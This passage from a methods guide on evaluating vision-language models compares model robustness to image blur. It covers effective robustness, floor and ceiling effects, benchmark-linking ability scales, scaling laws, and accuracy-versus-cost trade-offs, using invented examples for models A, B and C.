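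Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers and fitted the line to the 78 that had ordinary training. Clean accuracy almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set. Most techniques meant to improve robustness did not raise models above the line on such natural changes. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes did, by 1 to 2 points among the most accurate models. Robustness to artificial corruptions at best weakly predicted robustness to naturally different photographs, which is another reason for the team to test on real user images.

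A model can also rise above the line by becoming worse at both tasks. On video frames that people can barely tell apart, classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet those built on the common ResNet50 design were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary ResNet50. Taori and colleagues call this comparison with the ordinary model relative robustness, but Sui and colleagues use the term differently.

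The choice of clean test can change which model appears more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with others trained on captioned photographs from the YFCC collection. Each group appeared more robust when the clean test came from the other group's training collection. A model does worse on a clean test that doesn't resemble its training data, so the line predicts too low a score for it on altered data, and its actual score looks impressive.

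Shi and colleagues solve this by predicting from both clean tests at once:

predicted log-odds = w₁ × log-odds on clean test 1 + w₂ × log-odds on clean test 2 + constant

Models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, had an average advantage of 5.96 points when ImageNet was the only clean test, but no advantage when both tests were used.

The corrected method requires knowing what every model trained on, so, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot be used directly on models with private training data. Contamination creates the same difficulty. Suppose some of the questions were in A's training data, which raised its score on clean images from 86% to 90% but did not help with the blurred versions. The first of the two lines predicts 78.8% from a clean score of 86%, so without contamination A's effective robustness would be +2.2 points instead of −3.5.

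*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports a weak correlation between capability and robustness, so there may be no usable line for multimodal models. The team could check this for one type of blur with 30 small open-weight models, for about $84 in GPU time, but they would have to extrapolate the line well beyond those models' scores to reach A. Effective robustness is therefore more useful for comparing C with its peers than for judging A.

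### Floors and ceilings

A model's robustness is hard to measure when it scores near the bottom or top of a test's range. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that scores 28% can lose only about 3 points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing. Two models that score 98% and 99% may differ greatly in ability if the test has no questions hard enough to separate them. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the five best coding models scored within 1.3 points of one another on a coding benchmark but spanned 9.1 points on a science benchmark.

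Image benchmarks contain both very easy questions and faulty ones. In the 18 that Yuan and colleagues examined, 12 models averaged above 90% on 49.7% of the questions. All 12 failed on another 695 questions, and human reviewers found faults in 27.8% of those. Some of the answer keys are wrong, so a perfect model would score below 100%.

The team can reduce these effects by comparing A and C within groups of similar difficulty. In this invented example, both models lose about 7 points on average under blur.

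| Difficulty | Questions | A, clean | A, drop | C, clean | C, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 99% | 1 point | 93% | 6 points |
| Medium | 300 | 90% | 8 points | 50% | 12 points |
| Hard | 200 | 65% | 20 points | 26% | 1 point |

C was already scoring at chance level on the hard questions, so its score there could hardly fall. On the other 800, A lost 3.6 points and C lost 8.3. The questions have to be grouped by other models' results, because grouping them by A's or C's own answers would let chance affect the comparison.

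Testing only the questions that both models answered correctly on clean images hides wrong answers that become right. It is also unfair to the weaker model, because more of its right answers are lucky guesses. If C scores 60% on four-option questions and guesses at random on questions it can't answer, about 22% of its right answers are lucky. If it guessed afresh in a second run on the *same* clean images, it would get about 17% of the questions it first answered correctly wrong. For A, which scores 90%, the figure is about 3%. The team can correct for this by using one clean run to choose the questions and another as the baseline for measuring the drop.

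The team could also vary the severity instead of comparing accuracy at a single level. Vohra and Xu did this when they measured the smallest text that each model could read. The team could increase the blur until each model has lost half of its above-chance accuracy, which A might do at a radius of 6 pixels and C at 4. The comparison then uses the middle of each model's accuracy range. This method takes more calls, and it works only for corruptions that do more damage as they get stronger.

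### Ability scales that link benchmarks

When no single benchmark suits both a weak and a strong model, evaluators can link an easy benchmark to a hard one through models tested on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this by applying the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each benchmark then has a difficulty and a slope, which corresponds to a question's discrimination. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

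Suppose models X and Y have no benchmark in common. X scored 50% on an easy benchmark and Y scored 50% on a hard one. A third model took both and scored 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the third model's ability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points more difficult, and Y's ability is 20 points higher than X's. In practice, software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from many overlapping scores.

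A model's real scores link benchmarks in the same way. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

Epoch uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch first rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, the best achievable score counts as one. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that a model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores near either end contain little information. The index gives each model a 90% interval as well as an average.

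The same gap in ability can look large or small in percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The main objection is that one number cannot describe a model that is strong at some tasks and weak at others. Ho and colleagues found that on GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark, Gemini models did better than the scale predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a weaker second pattern in the scores, which separates skill at agent tasks from skill at vision and some mathematics. Claude models were furthest toward the agent side. This pattern was only borderline significant, but it involves vision, which is the ability an image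 evaluation measures.

Epoch AI defends the use of a single scale by reporting a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. However, it notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation. Mixing very small and very large models would have the same effect, so a high correlation across all sizes does not guarantee that the scale can rank two models of similar strength.

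There are several other objections:

- Lewis argues in Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant meaning. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this depends on the assumed shape of the curve.
- The result depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions stay the same.
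- The ADeLe Team, who propose measuring predefined abilities instead, object that aggregate scores assume that the test conditions match the conditions of use.
- Epoch AI says that its coverage of smaller models is spottier, so a model like C may have no value or a very uncertain one.

Most of the 59 benchmarks test text, code or agent tasks, and none measures robustness to corrupted images. The index can help the team judge roughly how far apart A and C are, but it cannot replace a test on the team's own photographs. With enough models, a team could treat the clean and blurred versions of its test as two linked benchmarks. If the blurred version turned out to be 6 points more difficult, a model that scored well below the score predicted for it on that version would be unusually fragile for its ability.

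### From small open models to large closed ones

Testing C on everything costs about $50, so it would be convenient if results on small models predicted how A behaves. Zhao and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what changes with size. They tested 26 open-weight models from the QwenVL and InternVL families, named as having 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four benchmarks of high-resolution photographs. They also resized the images to between 224 and 4,096 pixels on the long side. They then fitted this formula to the error rates:

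error = floor + a ÷ N^α + b ÷ R^β

N is the number of parameters in the language part of the model and R is the number of image tokens. The floor is the error that would remain if both grew without limit.

On TreeBench, a test of visual reasoning, a much larger Qwen3-VL model would get only slightly more questions right. The fitted error at 6.6 billion parameters and 1,135 image tokens is 55.4%. Of this, 40 points are a floor that neither more parameters nor more image tokens would lower, 3.3 points depend on model size, and 12.1 depend on the number of image tokens. Quadrupling the parameters lowers the predicted error to 53.2%, and quadrupling the image tokens instead lowers it to 52.7%.

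Zhao and colleagues also followed individual questions through every size and resolution within each of the five model series:

| Group | Average accuracy | Share | Gain in probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | above 90% | 20.0% | not stated |
| Improves with scale | 20% to 90% | 49.4% | 23.9 points |
| Stays mostly wrong | below 20% | 30.7% | 1.4 points |

The gain is the difference in performance between the quarter of configurations with the most computation and the quarter with the least. The bottom group of questions gained 1.4 points overall, but 32.1% of those questions gained more than 5 points and 27.8% lost more than 5.

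The type of skill explained much more of the variation in the error floors than the type of scene did. Most floors for reading text and identifying objects were close to zero, so errors on those tasks may well disappear in a larger model. The floor for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite images was 78%.

These floors don't prove that A would fail on the same questions. Some of the questions may have wrong answer keys, and the bottom group can also include questions that larger models do solve. For example, the Qwen3-VL series has four sizes, each tested at six resolutions on most benchmarks. If only the largest model answered a question correctly, and only at four of the six resolutions, the question's average accuracy would be 4 out of 24, or 17%, and it would count as mostly wrong.

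Fitting the formula can produce a floor that does not exist. *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) fitted a one-resource formula of the same type to simulated data whose true floor was zero. The fitted floor accounted for 1% to 98% of the error, depending on the shape of the curve. The average gain of 1.4 points is better evidence than the fitted floors because it comes directly from the models' answers, but it covers only models up to 72 billion parameters.

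Even within a single series, extrapolation was less accurate than interpolation. When Zhao and colleagues predicted a middle size's error rates from the other sizes, their predictions were typically off by 4.5 points, compared with 7.4 points for the smallest or largest size. Predicting A's error rates would require extrapolating much further, from another model family to a model of unknown size.

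A trend within one family also does not isolate the effect of size. Zhao and colleagues note that larger models in a series may also differ in image encoder, training data and training method. They say the InternVL and QwenVL families gain similarly from a larger language part, but the median α was 0.19 for InternVL and 0.59 for QwenVL, counting only fits that did not hit a limit of the search. With these values, a model ten times as large would remove 35% of the size-related error in InternVL and 74% in QwenVL.

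The families also process images differently. Raising the resolution from 224 to 2,048 pixels left InternVL's tile count unchanged for 70.2% of questions but increased QwenVL's image token count at least 34-fold. A team that studied only InternVL could wrongly conclude that larger image files don't help multimodal models.

For the same reason, a comparison of two models from different families proves little about the effect of size. Rehman and Shafique found InternVL2.5-8B about as robust to corruption as Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They suggest that how well a model connects vision and language may matter more than scale. But the two models also differ in their encoders and training data, so the comparison shows only that a small model can match a larger one.

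None of this evidence covers how a large closed model responds to blur or rotation. The team can use C to debug its procedure and to find corruptions worth testing on A. Before predicting the size of A's drop, it should first try to predict the drop of the largest open model it can afford to run, using smaller models from the same family. If that prediction is off by 7 points, a prediction for A will probably be worse, and the $17 would be better spent on 100 calls to A.

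### Accuracy against cost

Plotting accuracy against cost per question makes it possible to compare models without knowing their sizes. Each point should represent one model at one reasoning setting, because changing the setting can affect the cost as much as changing the model.

The table gives invented accuracies for the team's three models. The costs follow from the prices in the team's budget, assuming 500 output tokens at the low setting, 3,000 at the default and 9,000 at the high.

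| Model and setting | Cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| C | $0.001 | 62% |
| B, low | $0.008 | 74% |
| B, default | $0.033 | 81% |
| A, low | $0.041 | 80% |
| A, default | $0.166 | 86% |
| A, high | $0.466 | 87% |

At default settings, A scores 5 points higher than B and costs five times as much. At its low setting, A costs more than B at its default and is slightly less accurate, so a buyer with 4 cents to spend per question has no reason to choose A. A's low setting is therefore not on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on both cost and accuracy. Moving from B to A at default settings costs about $2.70 for each additional correct answer. Moving A from default to high costs about $30 for each additional correct answer, and with 1,000 questions the 1-point gain could easily be due to chance.

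The frontier does not determine which model to buy. Ignatov applied eight common selection rules to 96 published frontiers and found that they typically picked five different models on the same frontier. On a typical frontier, 62.5% of the models were never the best choice at any fixed rate of exchange between log error and log cost. Accuracy per dollar is a particularly poor rule. It would pick C in this example, and it would rank a free program that guesses at random above all three models. A buyer should instead decide what an additional right answer is worth. If it is worth $5, the best choice in the table is A's default setting, and if it is worth $1, the best choice is B's default setting.

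The largest model that fits a computing budget is not always the best choice. Zhao and colleagues tested simple rules on their open-weight models, such as always taking the largest model or the most image tokens within the budget. These rules led to options that were on average 4.1 to 7.6 points less accurate than the best available. Choosing by the fitted formula reduced the gap to 0.8 points, even for sizes and resolutions left out of the fit.

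More reasoning does not raise every ability equally. Amin compared GPT-5.4 at two levels of computation and found that the higher level raised its science score by 7.8 points relative to what its coding score predicted. This result covers only one model and two text benchmarks, but it is a reason for the team to draw the plot from its own image questions instead of using a published curve.

The team should draw a second plot for corrupted images. Blur can move a point to the right as well as down, because a model may reason for longer when an image is unclear. If blur lowered A's accuracy at the default setting from 86% to 80% and made its replies 50% longer, the cost per question would rise from $0.166 to $0.241. The cost per correct answer would then rise from about $0.19 to $0.30, an increase of more than 50%, even though accuracy fell by only 6 points.
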